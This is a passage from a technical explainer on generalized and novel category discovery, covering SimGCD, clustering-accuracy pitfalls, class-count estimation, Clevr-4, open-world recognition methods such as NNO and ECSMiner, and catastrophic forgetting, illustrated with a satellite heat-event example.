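3. Assign each unlabelled input to the nearest centre, known or new. Keep each labelled input with its own class.
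4. Move each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeat from step 3 until nothing changes.

For the satellite's rejected pool, the known centres are at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, 0), and the operator asks for one new class. Suppose step 2 picks event 4, at (−0.5, −5). The other three new events are closer to it than to any known centre, so they join it. The large wildfire is 3.2 from the wildfire centre and 9.3 from event 4, so it rejoins the wildfire class. The new centre moves to (1, −4.9), and the assignments no longer change.

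A poorly chosen starting centre can lead to a wrong grouping. Step 2 usually picks an input with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre, so the large wildfire has about a 7% chance of being picked. If it is picked, the four new events are all closer to the centres of known classes, so three join the missile launches and one joins the wildfires. If there are enough labelled examples to keep the known centres in place, the procedure stops there, with a "new class" that contains only the large wildfire. Running the procedure several times and keeping the result with the smallest total distance makes this error much less likely.

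### SimGCD

K-means is slow on large data sets, and it plays no part in training, so the boundaries between groups can't improve along with the features. Wen, Zhao and Qi (2022), in *Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery*, therefore asked whether the classifier head had really been the problem.

"Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery: A Baseline Study" trained a classification head with the true labels for all the data, which no real discovery method would have. The head did well on new classes, and training the features along with it helped further. This suggested that earlier heads did poorly because of their pseudo-labels, the model's own predictions used as training labels. Those heads assigned many new-class images to known classes, and they assigned far too many images to a few classes.

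SimGCD keeps the contrastive training of Vaze and colleagues but restores a classification head. The head has one learned prototype for every class, known or new, and computes class probabilities from the angles between an image's embedding and the prototypes. It learns from labelled images through ordinary supervised training. For unlabelled images, SimGCD uses *self-distillation*, which trains the model to match its prediction for one altered copy of an image to a sharpened version of its prediction for another copy.

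The head divides each similarity by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax, and a lower temperature gives sharper probabilities. If an image's similarities to two prototypes are 0.6 and 0.5, a temperature of 0.1 gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, while 0.05 gives 88% and 12%. Training the network towards the sharper probabilities gradually makes it more confident in its own groups.

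Self-distillation alone could collapse in the same way as raw pseudo-labels, so SimGCD adds a term for balance. The loss for unlabelled images is

average of [−Σ_k q′_k log p_k] − ε H(p̄)

Here p is the prediction for one copy, q′ is the sharpened prediction for the other, and p̄ is the average prediction over the batch. H is the *entropy* of p̄, which measures how evenly it is spread over the classes, and ε sets its weight in the loss. With two classes, H is 0.69 when p̄ is split equally, 0.33 when it is split 90 to 10, and 0 when it falls entirely on one class. Subtracting H from the loss favours an even spread over the batch but still allows each prediction to be confident.

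UNO forces its pseudo-labels to be split equally among classes, whereas SimGCD only penalises an unequal split. SimGCD's entropy term uses the average prediction over both known and new classes, so it also counters the bias towards known classes. Wen and colleagues report that this makes predictions more balanced and reduces the harm from a wrong guess at the number of classes. The term still favours classes of similar size, so a rare new class remains at a disadvantage.

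### What newer methods add

SimGCD became a common starting point for later work. *MedXplore* (2026), a method for medical images, builds on it. *Sharpness-aware Dynamic Anchor Selection for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) attributes SimGCD's success to self-distillation and the entropy term, but identifies a weakness in the pretrained feature extractor, which favours certain visual patterns whether or not they matter for the task.

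Several additions try to direct the network to the right evidence. *A Hidden Stumbling Block in Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) is about networks that attend to irrelevant regions of an image. According to the survey by He and colleagues, its remedy learns from the labelled data which patches are important and discards the others. The survey describes other methods with related aims:

- MOS uses a separate program to cut the main object out of its surroundings, then processes both and models how they go together. This is aimed at mistakes like grouping lorries beside the sea with ships.
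- A module by Dai and colleagues finds object parts that recur across images, without anyone having labelled the parts.
- ConGCD breaks an image into simpler visual components and combines the evidence from them.

Other methods use the hierarchy of classes, such as barn owl, owl and bird. A network that can't yet distinguish a new owl species from a barn owl may still classify it as an owl. SEAL trains on coarse and fine categories together and requires its predictions at each level to agree. If a new class belongs to a known broader category, that category provides some reliable supervision for it.

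HypCD represents hierarchies by embedding inputs in *hyperbolic* space. In ordinary space, a circle's circumference grows in proportion to its radius, and a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63. In hyperbolic space the circumference grows exponentially, and with a curvature of −1 a circle of the same radius measures about 69,000. The number of branches in a tree also grows exponentially with depth, so hyperbolic space can hold broad categories near its centre and many narrow ones further out, with enough room to keep neighbouring branches apart.

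He et al. conclude from their own benchmark that large-scale pretraining and hierarchical cues help discovery, but that assigning inputs to groups and estimating the number of classes remain difficult. Newer methods mostly improve the features, and many still use a SimGCD-style head to group inputs.

### Naming the groups

Every method described so far returns numbered groups. In *semantic category discovery*, which He and colleagues list as a separate task, the program must also give each group a name from an open vocabulary.

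A program can use a vision-language model such as CLIP to name a group much as it would classify a single image. It averages the embeddings of the group's images and picks the candidate name whose embedding is closest to that average. A language model can supply the candidates, or propose a name directly from captions of the images.

Text can also improve the groups before anyone names them. For example, it may separate two birds that look alike but match different descriptions. CLIP-GCD adds matching descriptions from a large body of text to each image's visual features. TextGCD uses a language model such as GPT-3 to help align text with images, and GET generates substitute text embeddings for images without captions.

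A name chosen this way has to come from concepts the model already has. Suppose the satellite also photographs its four new events, and their average embedding has a similarity of 0.31 to "gas flare", 0.27 to "volcano" and 0.22 to "missile launch". The program names the group "gas flare". If "gas flare" had not been on the list, it would have chosen "volcano", because some candidate always ranks first, as with softmax. Shu and colleagues similarly point out that an earlier method, which uses a vocabulary to recognise unknown classes, assumes that the vocabulary already contains their names.

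A language model that writes its own class names is not limited to a fixed list, but it still relies on what it learned in training. A model trained in 2018 and shown lung scans from the first COVID-19 patients might have proposed "viral pneumonia" or a phrase such as "pneumonia with unusual shadows". "Viral pneumonia" would have been true but would have hidden what was new about the group. The longer phrase would have described the images without identifying the disease, and doctors would still have had to find out what caused it.

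A class can be new to the classifier but already known to people. For example, a survey of river insects may have no labelled examples of a species that entomologists described long ago. A model trained on text about the species could save a good deal of work.

The risk is greatest for something nobody has described. If the four events were tests of a new weapon, an analyst who saw the name "gas flare" could decide to ignore them, whereas the name "group A" would have left the question open. A program could withhold the name when even the best candidate fits poorly, but it would need a cut-off for deciding that no known name fits. This is the open-set problem again, with names in place of classes.

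## How accurate is class discovery, and what does it take for granted?

Discovery methods return numbered groups, so anyone who wants to score them must first decide which group stands for which class. *Clustering accuracy* uses whichever one-to-one pairing of groups and true classes gives the most correct answers:

ACC = max over p of (1/M) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = p(ŷᵢ)]

Here M is the number of inputs, yᵢ is the true class of input i, ŷᵢ is its group, and p is a pairing that gives each group a different class. The bracket is 1 when its two sides are equal and 0 otherwise.

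Ten classes can be paired with ten groups in 3.6 million ways, and 200 classes allow far too many pairings to try. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best pairing without trying them all, using a table of how many members of each class are in each group.

### Why a high score can hide a missing class

Suppose 1,000 unlabelled inputs come from three new classes. Class A has 600 members, class B has 390 and class C has 10. Two methods return these groups:

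| Method | Groups | Correct inputs | Clustering accuracy | Average accuracy per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 A; 390 B with 10 C | 990 | 99% | 67% |
| 2 | 300 A; 300 A; 390 B; 10 C | 700 | 70% | 83% |

Method 1 never finds class C but scores 99%. Method 2 finds all three classes but scores only 70%, because the pairing can match class A to only one of its two groups, and the 300 inputs in the other group count as errors. A person could easily merge the two halves of class A, but would have to search through a group of 400 to find the ten members of class C. Averaging the accuracy of each class ranks Method 2 higher. When all classes are the same size, as in most discovery benchmarks, the two measures are equal.

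In generalized category discovery, the pairing can also hide confusion between known and new classes. The standard procedure pairs all groups with all classes, although labelled training has already fixed the meaning of some outputs. In an example from *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, a network assigns 46 members of a new class to a known class's output, 44 members of the known class to a new output, and only 12 inputs correctly. The highest-scoring pairing swaps the two outputs and counts the 90 errors as correct.

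The paper proposes keeping the known outputs fixed and pairing only the new ones. It re-scored seven combinations of method and feature extractor this way. Accuracy on new classes did not change on CIFAR-10 and changed by three percentage points or less on photographs of birds and aircraft. On Herbarium 19, a collection of pressed plants in 683 classes, the accuracy of SimGCD with CLIP features fell from 38.3% to 12.6%. The method ranked first dropped to fourth, and the one ranked sixth rose to first.

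Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023) report in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* that one of their classifiers put no images in any new class. The standard evaluation procedure still gave it an accuracy above zero on new classes.

### Benchmark results

He and colleagues collected published results for 35 methods of generalized category discovery. The table shows the percentage of new-class images that some of these methods placed correctly under the standard pairing. CUB covers 200 bird species, and FGVC-Aircraft covers 100 aircraft variants. DINO and DINOv2 are feature extractors trained without labels, DINO on ImageNet and DINOv2 on 142 million images.

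| Method | Feature extractor | CIFAR-10 | CUB | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank statistics, adapted | DINO | 60.5 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| UNO, adapted | DINO | 53.8 | 28.1 | 32.2 |
| Semi-supervised k-means | DINO | 88.2 | 48.7 | 46.9 |
| SimGCD | DINO | 98.1 | 57.7 | 51.8 |
| Best listed | DINO | 99.0 (FlipClass) | 82.4 (ConGCD) | 65.1 (HypCD) |
| Semi-supervised k-means | DINOv2 | 97.1 | 72.3 | 59.2 |
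| SimGCD | DINOv2 | 99.7 | 68.3 | 60.9 |
| Best listed | DINOv2 | 99.7 (SimGCD) | 93.4 (HypCD) | 84.1 (HypCD) |

CIFAR-10 is almost solved because its classes, such as cats and lorries, look very different. Birds and aircraft are harder because their classes differ only in small details. The best figures come from picking the top method for each dataset after seeing the test results. For example, with DINO, ConGCD leads on birds but places only 47.9% of images of new car models correctly, while the best method for cars reaches 66.8%.

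Much of the progress on birds comes from better features. Vaze and colleagues report that plain k-means, which uses no labels, had an accuracy of 32.1% on new bird species with DINO features and 71.1% with DINOv2 features, higher than SimGCD's 68.3% with DINOv2. On aircraft, k-means improved only from 16.8% to 19.9%, so the discovery methods contribute much more there. DINOv2's pretraining data may have included the supposedly new classes, a problem that also affects tests of rejection.

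Recent figures for harder versions of the task are much lower. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) tests three methods on birds when the new species arrive over five sessions instead of all at once. The methods place between 38% and 52% of new-class images correctly, depending on method and session. The seven combinations in *Semantic Mismapping* also score below HypCD with DINOv2, reaching at most 75% on birds and 58% on aircraft, though they use DINO or CLIP features instead.

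The benchmarks also supply many examples of each new class. Based on the data-set sizes that He and colleagues list, a new class has about 5,000 unlabelled images in CIFAR-10, 67 in FGVC-Aircraft and 30 in CUB. These results don't show how a method would perform on a class with only four examples, like the new events in the satellite example. Accuracy can also be low when examples are plentiful. The full ImageNet set has about 1,300 images per class, but methods must separate 500 new classes, and the best listed accuracy on them is 56.5%.

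### When nobody knows the number of classes

Most of these results assume a known number of classes. Some methods need this number before training starts. For example, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery*, set one fixed target point for every class, known or new, and train the embeddings to move towards these points. Their method therefore needs the number of classes to be given or estimated first.

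A common method estimates the number of classes by running k-means on all the data with different numbers of groups and checking how well each result sorts the labelled images. Accuracy on those images should peak near the right number, because too few groups merge known classes and too many split them. Brent's algorithm, a search procedure, finds the peak without trying every number. Like the system of Shu and colleagues, deep transfer clustering sets some known classes aside. It chooses the number of groups that recovers them well and gives compact, well-separated groups.

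Other estimators rely more on the structure of the data:

- GPC describes each group by a bell-shaped distribution, and splits or merges groups during training.
- CMS uses hierarchical clustering, and merges the pair of groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups.
- DCCL links similar images into a network and looks for densely connected communities.
- A method by Perez and colleagues asks a person whether selected pairs of images show the same class. When He and colleagues tested it on birds, they sampled 0.1% of the possible pairs of labelled images, or about 1,100 pairs.

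The estimates below count known and new classes together.

| Estimator | Feature extractor | CIFAR-10 | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True number* | | *10* | *200* | *196* | *100* |
| K-means checked on labelled images | DINO | 9 | 231 | 230 | – |
| K-means checked on labelled images | DINOv2 | 10 | 211 | 215 | 105 |
| GPC | DINO | 10 | 212 | 201 | – |
| CMS | DINO | – | 170 | 156 | 98 |
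| DCCL | DINO | 14 | 172 | 192 | – |
| Perez and colleagues | DINOv2 | 10 | 202 | 194 | 123 |

An estimate of 231 bird species is 15.5% too high when the true number is 200. Since 100 of those species are already known, the estimate implies 131 new species instead of 100, an error of 31%. For cars, CMS's estimate of 156 models implies only 58 new ones, although there are 98. If the known classes keep their own groups and the new classes are equally large, clustering accuracy on the new models can't exceed 58/98, or 59%, however good the features are.

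No estimator in the table is reliable on every data set. The pair-based method is within two classes of the true number for birds and cars but overestimates the number of aircraft classes by 23. Better features help the k-means estimator, as its DINOv2 results show. An estimator validated on labelled bird species would probably overestimate the number of new classes if they were whole families of birds.

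### When some classes are rare

Many methods, including UNO and SimGCD, favour groups of similar size to prevent collapse. *SelEx* (Rastegar, Salehi and colleagues, 2024) goes further and creates pseudo-labels with a version of k-means that makes all groups equally large. In the example with classes of 600, 390 and 10 inputs, equal groups would hold about 333 inputs each. The ten members of class C would share a group with at least 323 others, and accuracy could not exceed 68%.

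This design works well when the classes are equally large. With DINO features, SelEx places 72.8% of new-class birds correctly, compared with SimGCD's 57.7%. On Herbarium 19, where some species have many more specimens than others, SelEx scores 31.3% and SimGCD 36.4%. Equal group sizes may explain this reversal, but the methods also differ in other ways.

Every method listed by He and colleagues has low accuracy on Herbarium 19. The best, SEAL, places 48.2% of images from new classes correctly. The set is difficult because its class sizes are uneven and it has more than three times as many classes as the bird benchmark. The scores are probably still too high, since they use the standard pairing. With the known outputs fixed, the seven combinations in *Semantic Mismapping* score between 12.6% and 18.5%.

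Some methods for *long-tailed* data, in which a few classes are common and many are rare, try to learn the class sizes during training. BYOP estimates the sizes from the network's current predictions, regroups the data to match and repeats the process. NCDLR relaxes the requirement that groups be equally large, and GCDLR gives rare classes more weight. However, estimating sizes from a method's own groups is circular when the method hasn't found a class. If the ten members of class C are already in class B's group, the method will estimate that class B has 400 members, and nothing in that estimate will indicate a third class.

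### When the test uses new images

Researchers usually score a discovery method on the same unlabelled images used to train it. They test ordinary classifiers more strictly, on images not used in training. Scoring on the training images makes sense if the goal is to sort a fixed archive, such as a museum's insect collection, but not if the groups must also work for images that arrive later.

The results that He and colleagues collected do not isolate the effect of scoring a method on its training images instead of unseen ones. In its original test, a method called OwMatch correctly placed 63.9% of unseen new-class images from CIFAR-100. When He and colleagues reran it and scored it on its training images, it reached 79.1%. They also gave it a stronger feature extractor and divided the data differently, so the choice of scoring images may explain only part of the gap.

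### When the known classes are a poor guide

Using labels from known classes sometimes makes discovery worse when those classes have little in common with the unlabelled ones. *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance* (2023) found this using groups of ImageNet classes that varied in how similar the labelled and unlabelled classes were. When similarity was low, adjusting how much the labels counted improved results by about 5%.

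A likely reason is that a network trained on labels also learns what to ignore. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart may stop representing the background, and would then lack the features needed to group photographs of beaches, forests and streets.

Zhu and colleagues note that similarity to known classes makes a new class easier to group but harder to reject. Grouping is easier because more of what the network has learned applies to the new class. In a system that rejects inputs before grouping them, the new classes most likely to be rejected are therefore those for which the known classes help least with grouping.

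### When recording conditions change

A change of camera, season or place can separate inputs that belong together. Suppose two satellites record the four new heat events, and a calibration difference adds 4 to the first number of each embedding from one of them. If that satellite records events 1 and 2, their embeddings move to (5, −5) and (5.5, −5), while those of events 3 and 4 stay at (2, −4.5) and (−0.5, −5). Hierarchical clustering with a cut-off of 3, which previously put all four events in one group, now returns two groups, one for each satellite.

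Researchers study this problem with data sets such as DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and sketches. A useful method should group a sketch of a bicycle with photographs of bicycles, not with other sketches. HiLo, a 2025 method, is designed to separate features of the object from features of the style. It also trains on blends of image patches and introduces difficult changes of style gradually.

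He et al. list six methods for changed conditions, but their main benchmark covers only the two basic discovery tasks. One of the six, SAN, gives all new classes the same "unknown" label, so it does not separate them. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CUB is weak evidence of how a method would perform after a sensor was replaced.

### Clevr-4: four correct answers for the same images

Vaze and colleagues built a data set, Clevr-4, to test whether discovery methods follow the rule that the labels imply. Each computer-generated image shows one to ten objects. Shape, texture, colour and count each have ten possible values, and the program that makes the images chooses each property independently. The same images can therefore be sorted correctly in four ways, and an image's class by shape doesn't help predict its class by colour.

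In each test, the method receives labels for five classes under one sorting rule and must find the other five. Under the colour rule, for example, red and blue might be among the labelled classes, and the method would have to form new groups for colours such as green. Every rule gives ten classes, so the method can't tell which rule to use from the number of classes.

The table shows clustering accuracy on all ten classes. Random sorting would give about 10%.

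| Sorting rule | K-means on DINOv2 features, no labels | SimGCD, small network trained from scratch | SimGCD, starting from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 98.1% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Colour | 11.6% | 96.7% | 87.4% |
| Texture | 11.6% | 58.1% | 76.5% |
| Count | 12.8% | 67.6% | 51.3% |

Without labels, the DINOv2 features produce groups based almost entirely on shape. These groups are nearly perfect when scored by the shape rule and close to random when scored by the other three. MAE, another network trained without labels, does better on colour, with 64.7% accuracy on colour and 13.5% on shape. No single grouping could score well on all four rules, however good the network.

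Labels can change the rule that a method follows. With DINOv2, they raise accuracy on colour from 11.6% to 87.4%, but they work less well for texture and count. For both, the small network trained from scratch recognises at least 95% of images from known classes, but it correctly places only 40.2% of new-texture images and 53.9% of new-count images. The same kind of network reaches 99.1% on texture and 96.8% on count when it has labels for every class. It can therefore represent the differences between classes, but SimGCD doesn't reliably extend what it learns from five labelled classes to the other five.

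Pretraining can also make it harder for a method to learn the categories that labels define. SimGCD is worse at sorting images by count when it starts from DINOv2 than from scratch, probably because it inherits the bias toward shape. Standard bird benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because the pretrained features already suit the way people classify birds, so a method can score well without learning much from the labels. However, Clevr-4 images are artificial, and Vaze and colleagues caution that findings from them may not always apply to photographs.

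### Is a new class found or chosen?

Clevr-4 suggests that people choose the sorting rule, but once they have chosen it, whether two images belong together is a matter of fact. A picture of seven green cubes contains seven objects whether or not anyone wants to sort by count. Vaze and colleagues found that networks trained with labels for small counts placed larger, unlabelled counts in the right order.

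The choice of sorting rule is easy to overlook because it depends on the pretrained network and routine training steps as well as the labels. Randomly changing an image's colours teaches a network to ignore colour, while heavy cropping can remove some of the objects it needs to count. Vaze and colleagues found that these steps substantially reduced accuracy under the colour and count rules. *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning* (2026) makes the choice explicit by giving language and vision-language models a separate written prompt for each sorting rule. It uses a version of Clevr-4 with 10,531 images.

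A low clustering accuracy can therefore mean that the groups are poor, or that they are good under a different rule. Researchers can't tell which from the score unless someone has labelled the data under both rules. The satellite's known classes are based on the causes of events, so a discovery method should look for new causes. If the operator had labelled the same events by the terrain beneath them, the four new events might have belonged to the known classes desert and sea, leaving no new class to discover.

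## Can a running system turn rejected inputs into classes it recognises?

After its rejected inputs have been sorted into groups, a classifier will still label the next input of the same kind "unknown" until someone adds the new class. *Open-world recognition* is the task of adding classes repeatedly while the classifier is in use. *Managing the unknown in machine learning* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as open-set recognition combined with *class-incremental learning*, in which a classifier gains classes over time without retraining from scratch.

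### A cycle of detection, labelling and updating

Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, defined the task before they designed OpenMax. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, divide it into four steps, which the system repeats for as long as it runs:

1. Detect inputs that belong to no known class.
2. Choose which of them to label.
3. Label them. If they turn out to contain m new classes, the list of known classes grows by m.
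4. Update the classifier so that it recognises the new classes as well as the old ones.

The definition also requires every new class to have low open-space risk. Otherwise, the classifier could assign all the space around the first added class to that class and stop rejecting inputs there. Bendale and Boult would like all the steps to be automatic, but they assume that people supply the labels.

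### The nearest non-outlier algorithm

Their own system extends the *nearest class mean* classifier, which gives an input the label of the class with the closest average. The extended version, *nearest non-outlier* (NNO), computes a score for each class k:

f_k(x) = C × (1 − ‖Wx − Wμ_k‖ / τ)

Here μ_k is the class average, C is a positive constant, and W is a learned transformation that makes distances reflect differences between classes. The score is positive only if the input is within a distance τ of the class average. If no class has a positive score, NNO labels the input "unknown".

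If W changes nothing and τ is 3, NNO is the same as the satellite's rejecting classifier. Suppose an analyst examines the four rejected events and labels them "gas flare". NNO adds their average, (1, −4.9), to its list. A fifth event at (2.5, −5.5) is 5.7 from a typical missile launch, so the old classifier would have rejected it. But it is 1.6 from the new average, so NNO labels it a gas flare.

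Adding a class requires almost no computation beyond extracting features. Bendale and Boult needed 15 hours to learn W from 50 classes and 22 hours to learn it from 200, but after that each new class required only computing an average. W and τ stay fixed, which keeps the old averages valid but prevents NNO from learning a feature it lacks. If W gives no weight to flicker, a weapon that differs from a missile launch only in its flicker will get the same score as a missile launch, however many labelled examples people provide.

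In the largest test, Bendale and Boult learned NNO's W from 200 ImageNet classes and then added 300 more classes. They tested NNO on images from these 500 classes and from 500 others that it never learned. It did almost 74% better than the nearest class mean classifier, which has no "unknown" output and so got every image from the other 500 classes wrong. In a smaller test, adding a cut-off on the nearest class mean classifier's softmax probabilities hardly helped.

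The comparison shows that NNO can gain classes and still reject unknown inputs, but it does not test whether NNO can learn new classes from the inputs it rejects. The averages for new classes came from ImageNet's labelled training images, so rejection errors had no effect on what NNO learned. Bendale and Boult also chose τ with sample images from unknown classes, which an operator may not have.

Labelling the rejected inputs is the step that takes the most human effort. *Knowledge is Never Enough* (2019) proposes a system for robots that uses images from the web to reduce the need for human help. This should work for a household object that the robot has never seen, because other people have photographed it, but it offers little for something that nobody has described.

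### ECSMiner

NNO relies on people to notice that several unknown inputs belong together, whereas ECSMiner looks for such groups automatically. *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints* (Masud, Gao and colleagues, 2009) presents ECSMiner as a method for data that arrive continuously, such as network connections or card payments. Known classes in such data may *drift*, or change gradually, so an input can look unfamiliar without belonging to a new class.

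The system must classify each input within a time limit, T_c, and receives the input's true label after a longer delay, T_l. With card payments, for example, the true label may arrive only when a customer reports a fraud. Masud and colleagues measure both periods by the number of inputs that arrive in the meantime. In one set of tests, T_c was 400 inputs and T_l was 1,000.

ECSMiner works as follows:

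1. Train one classifier on each block of 2,000 labelled inputs, and keep the best six classifiers. Summarise each block as about 50 balls, each just large enough to hold a cluster of training inputs.
2. If a new input falls inside any ball of any of the six classifiers, label it at once by majority vote. If it falls outside all of them, store it in a buffer.
3. At intervals, compute a score for the stored inputs that compares their distance from one another with their distance from known classes.
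4. Declare a new class if more than q inputs have positive scores according to all six classifiers. Masud and colleagues set q to 50.
5. If an input has waited for T_c without joining a new class, label it by majority vote after all.
6. When the true labels of another 2,000 inputs have arrived, train a new classifier on them and drop the least accurate of the seven.

The score in step 3 is

(D_known − D_buffer) / max(D_known, D_buffer)

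D_buffer is an input's average distance to its q nearest neighbours in the buffer. D_known is the smallest of the input's average distances to the q nearest members of each known class. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the input is closer to other stored inputs than to any known class. To save time, ECSMiner computes approximate scores for clusters of stored inputs.

Suppose q is 2, and each of the satellite's known classes consists of copies of its typical event. The buffer holds the four new events and the large wildfire. Event 1's average distance is 0.8 to its two nearest neighbours in the buffer and 5.8 to the missile launches, so its score is (5.8 − 0.8)/5.8, or 0.86. The other three new events score between 0.71 and 0.89. The wildfire scores −0.67, because it is much closer to other wildfires than to anything in the buffer. The number of events with positive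 scores is four, which is more than q, so ECSMiner declares a new class and leaves the wildfire out.

With q at 50, four events could never form a new class. When their time ran out, step 5 would give them known labels. If the six classifiers voted like the closed-set classifier, they would label three of the events missile launches and one a wildfire. ECSMiner therefore cannot permanently label an event "unknown", and it is poorly suited to threats that occur only a few times. With a lower q, it would detect smaller classes but also make more false discoveries. Masud and colleagues got the best results with q between 20 and 100.

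ECSMiner was tested against OLINDDA, an earlier novelty detector, which was paired with a set of ordinary classifiers for the test. One version kept a separate OLINDDA model for each class, and the other kept a single model of all the classes known so far.

| Data | Method | New-class inputs missed | Known-class inputs labelled new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network connections | ECSMiner, decision trees | 1.0% | 0.9% |
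| Network connections | ECSMiner, nearest neighbours | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| Network connections | OLINDDA, one model per class | 13.2% | 4.3% |
| Network connections | OLINDDA, single model | 96.9% | 0.03% |
| Forest types | ECSMiner, decision trees | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Forest types | ECSMiner, nearest neighbours | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Forest types | OLINDDA, one model per class | 30.7% | 1.1% |
| Forest types | OLINDDA, single model | 70.1% | 0.2% |

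On artificial data in which classes drifted but no new ones appeared, ECSMiner never wrongly detected a new class, while the two OLINDDA versions wrongly labelled 2.4% and 1.1% of inputs as new.

These conditions favoured a method that waits for large groups. In the forest data, 12,226 of the first 100,000 inputs came from new classes, so the buffer could fill quickly. ECSMiner missed only 15 of these new-class inputs. The method also assumes that the true label of every input eventually arrives, which would mean about 490,000 labels for the network data. When Masud and colleagues lengthened the labelling delay, errors increased because the classifiers were more out of date. Allowing more time for each decision reduced errors.

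### How an update can erase old classes

Neural networks are harder to extend than a list of averages because their classes share the same weights. Training on new examples changes those weights, which may sharply reduce accuracy on old classes. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

The satellite's closed-set classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose engineers add a fourth logit for gas flares, equal to −b plus an adjustable constant that starts at 0, and then train the classifier only on the four new events. Raising the constant makes "gas flare" more probable for all four, so it always lowers the loss, because the training data contain no old examples whose loss would rise. Once the constant reaches 5, a typical missile launch has logits of 4, 0, −4 and 5, and the classifier labels it a gas flare. It also mislabels a typical wildfire as a gas flare. A typical space launch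 keeps its label, because its own logit is 4 and its gas-flare logit is only 1.

To measure forgetting, researchers test the old classes again after each update. A common formula for K old classes is

F = (1/K) × Σ_k (best earlier accuracy on class k − current accuracy on class k)

On typical events, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% for missile launches and wildfires and stayed at 100% for space launches, so F is 67 percentage points. Overall accuracy could hide these losses. The updated classifier would get 98% right in a test with 97 gas flares and one typical event from each old class.

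Part of a measured drop in accuracy may come from the added classes rather than from damage done by training, because a classifier with more classes has more ways to be wrong. Comparing the updated network with one trained on all the classes at once helps to separate the two effects.

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored examples of old classes into the new training data. With a few missile launches among the gas flares, raising the constant too far would increase the loss. He and colleagues describe other approaches for systems that no longer have the old data:

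- NCDwF generates artificial embeddings to stand in for the discarded examples.
- FRoST stores a typical embedding for each class and trains the updated network to produce features like those of the old one.
- GM learns new classes in one branch of the network and then merges them into a second branch that preserves earlier knowledge.
- VB-CGCD describes each class by its average and spread, and assigns inputs to the nearest class with the spread taken into account. In this respect it resembles NNO.

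ECSMiner deliberately discards outdated classes. If only its oldest classifier was trained on a class, ECSMiner treats that class as outdated and removes the classifier. If the class returns, ECSMiner detects it as new. This keeps the system current, but if a network attack returned after a long absence, the system would report it to the analyst as new, with nothing to connect it to the earlier investigation.

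### Continual discovery

*Continual category discovery* removes most of the human labelling from the cycle. The network first trains on labelled known classes. It then receives a series of unlabelled batches and must find the new classes in each one while still recognising the old ones. According to He and colleagues, some methods assume that each batch contains only new classes, while others allow known classes as well. The second assumption better suits a pool of rejected inputs, which usually contains both.

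Some of these methods resemble the earlier stages of the cycle. DEAN separates known from unknown inputs before it groups them. Happy tries different numbers of classes and keeps the number with the best *silhouette score*. Like ECSMiner's score, this compares distances within groups to distances between groups. iGCD looks for peaks in the density of the embeddings and counts each peak as a class.

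The method has to estimate the number of classes again for each batch, and it builds on the classes it found earlier. If it splits gas flares into two classes in the first batch, it treats both as known classes in the second. Such mistakes are likely, because the continual methods tested on birds classified about half of the new-class images correctly at best.

### Discovery from a single input

On-the-fly discovery assigns each input to a class as soon as it arrives. SMILE, the first method for this task, converts each input's embedding into a short code of zeros and ones and treats every distinct code as a class. An input whose code hasn't appeared before therefore creates a new class.

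Under this rule, a small change in an input can flip a digit of its code and put it in a different class. A simplified code could record only whether each number in the satellite's embedding is positive. Events 1, 2 and 3 would get the code 10, but Event 4, whose first number is −0.5, would get 00 and become a class of its own. Longer codes can distinguish more classes (a 12-digit code has 4,096 possible values), but they also give each class more ways to split.

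PHE reduces this problem by giving each class a central code and accepting any input whose code differs from the central code by at most a set number of digits. If the limit is one digit, a class centred on 10110 also accepts 10111. An input too far from every centre starts a new class. Like NNO, PHE uses a distance cut-off, though it applies the cut-off to codes, and it has the same trade-off between splitting old classes and absorbing new ones.

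DiffGRE prepares a model for new classes by generating images of imaginary ones during training and discarding any images that look too much like known classes. As with the fake unknown inputs in ARPL, the benefit depends on how closely the imaginary classes resemble real new ones.

A warning system could combine on-the-fly discovery with a rule like ECSMiner's. The first input would create a provisional class, which would become permanent only after enough similar inputs arrived.

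### What a few human labels can do

Grouping can reduce the number of labels that people have to provide. If a pool of 9,000 inputs falls into 30 groups, an analyst who examines five inputs from each group looks at 150 instead of 9,000. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that class discovery could speed up the labelling of new medical images.

The saving depends on how pure the groups are. If 20% of a group's members are known-class inputs rejected by mistake, a random sample of five will include at least one of them only 67% of the time. The analyst would need to examine 14 for a 95% chance. Rare classes are much harder to find. In the earlier example, a discovery method put all ten members of class C in a group of 400. An analyst would have to examine about 100 of the 400 for a 95% chance of seeing a member of class C.

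Instead of sampling at random, analysts could start with the inputs farthest from the group's centre, where mistakes are more likely, or compare selected pairs, as in the method of Perez and colleagues. Either approach can direct their time to doubtful cases, but only if those cases look doubtful in the embedding. If class C has the same embeddings as class B, its members will look as typical as any others.

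### Network attacks and malware

The network data in the ECSMiner tests come from KDD Cup 99, which contains connection records gathered over two weeks at MIT Lincoln Labs. The records cover normal connections and 22 types of attack. ECSMiner had a miss rate of 1.0% and a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, which is impressive for a stream in which classes appear and disappear often. But these results are weak evidence about current networks, because the data are old and cover one short period. Masud and colleagues list network traffic as a subject for future work.

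A detector with a low false-alarm rate can also raise an unmanageable number of alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a network's million connections belong to a new kind of attack, and a detector has the same error rates as ECSMiner. It would catch 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 9,000 other connections, so only about 1% of the flagged connections would belong to the attack.

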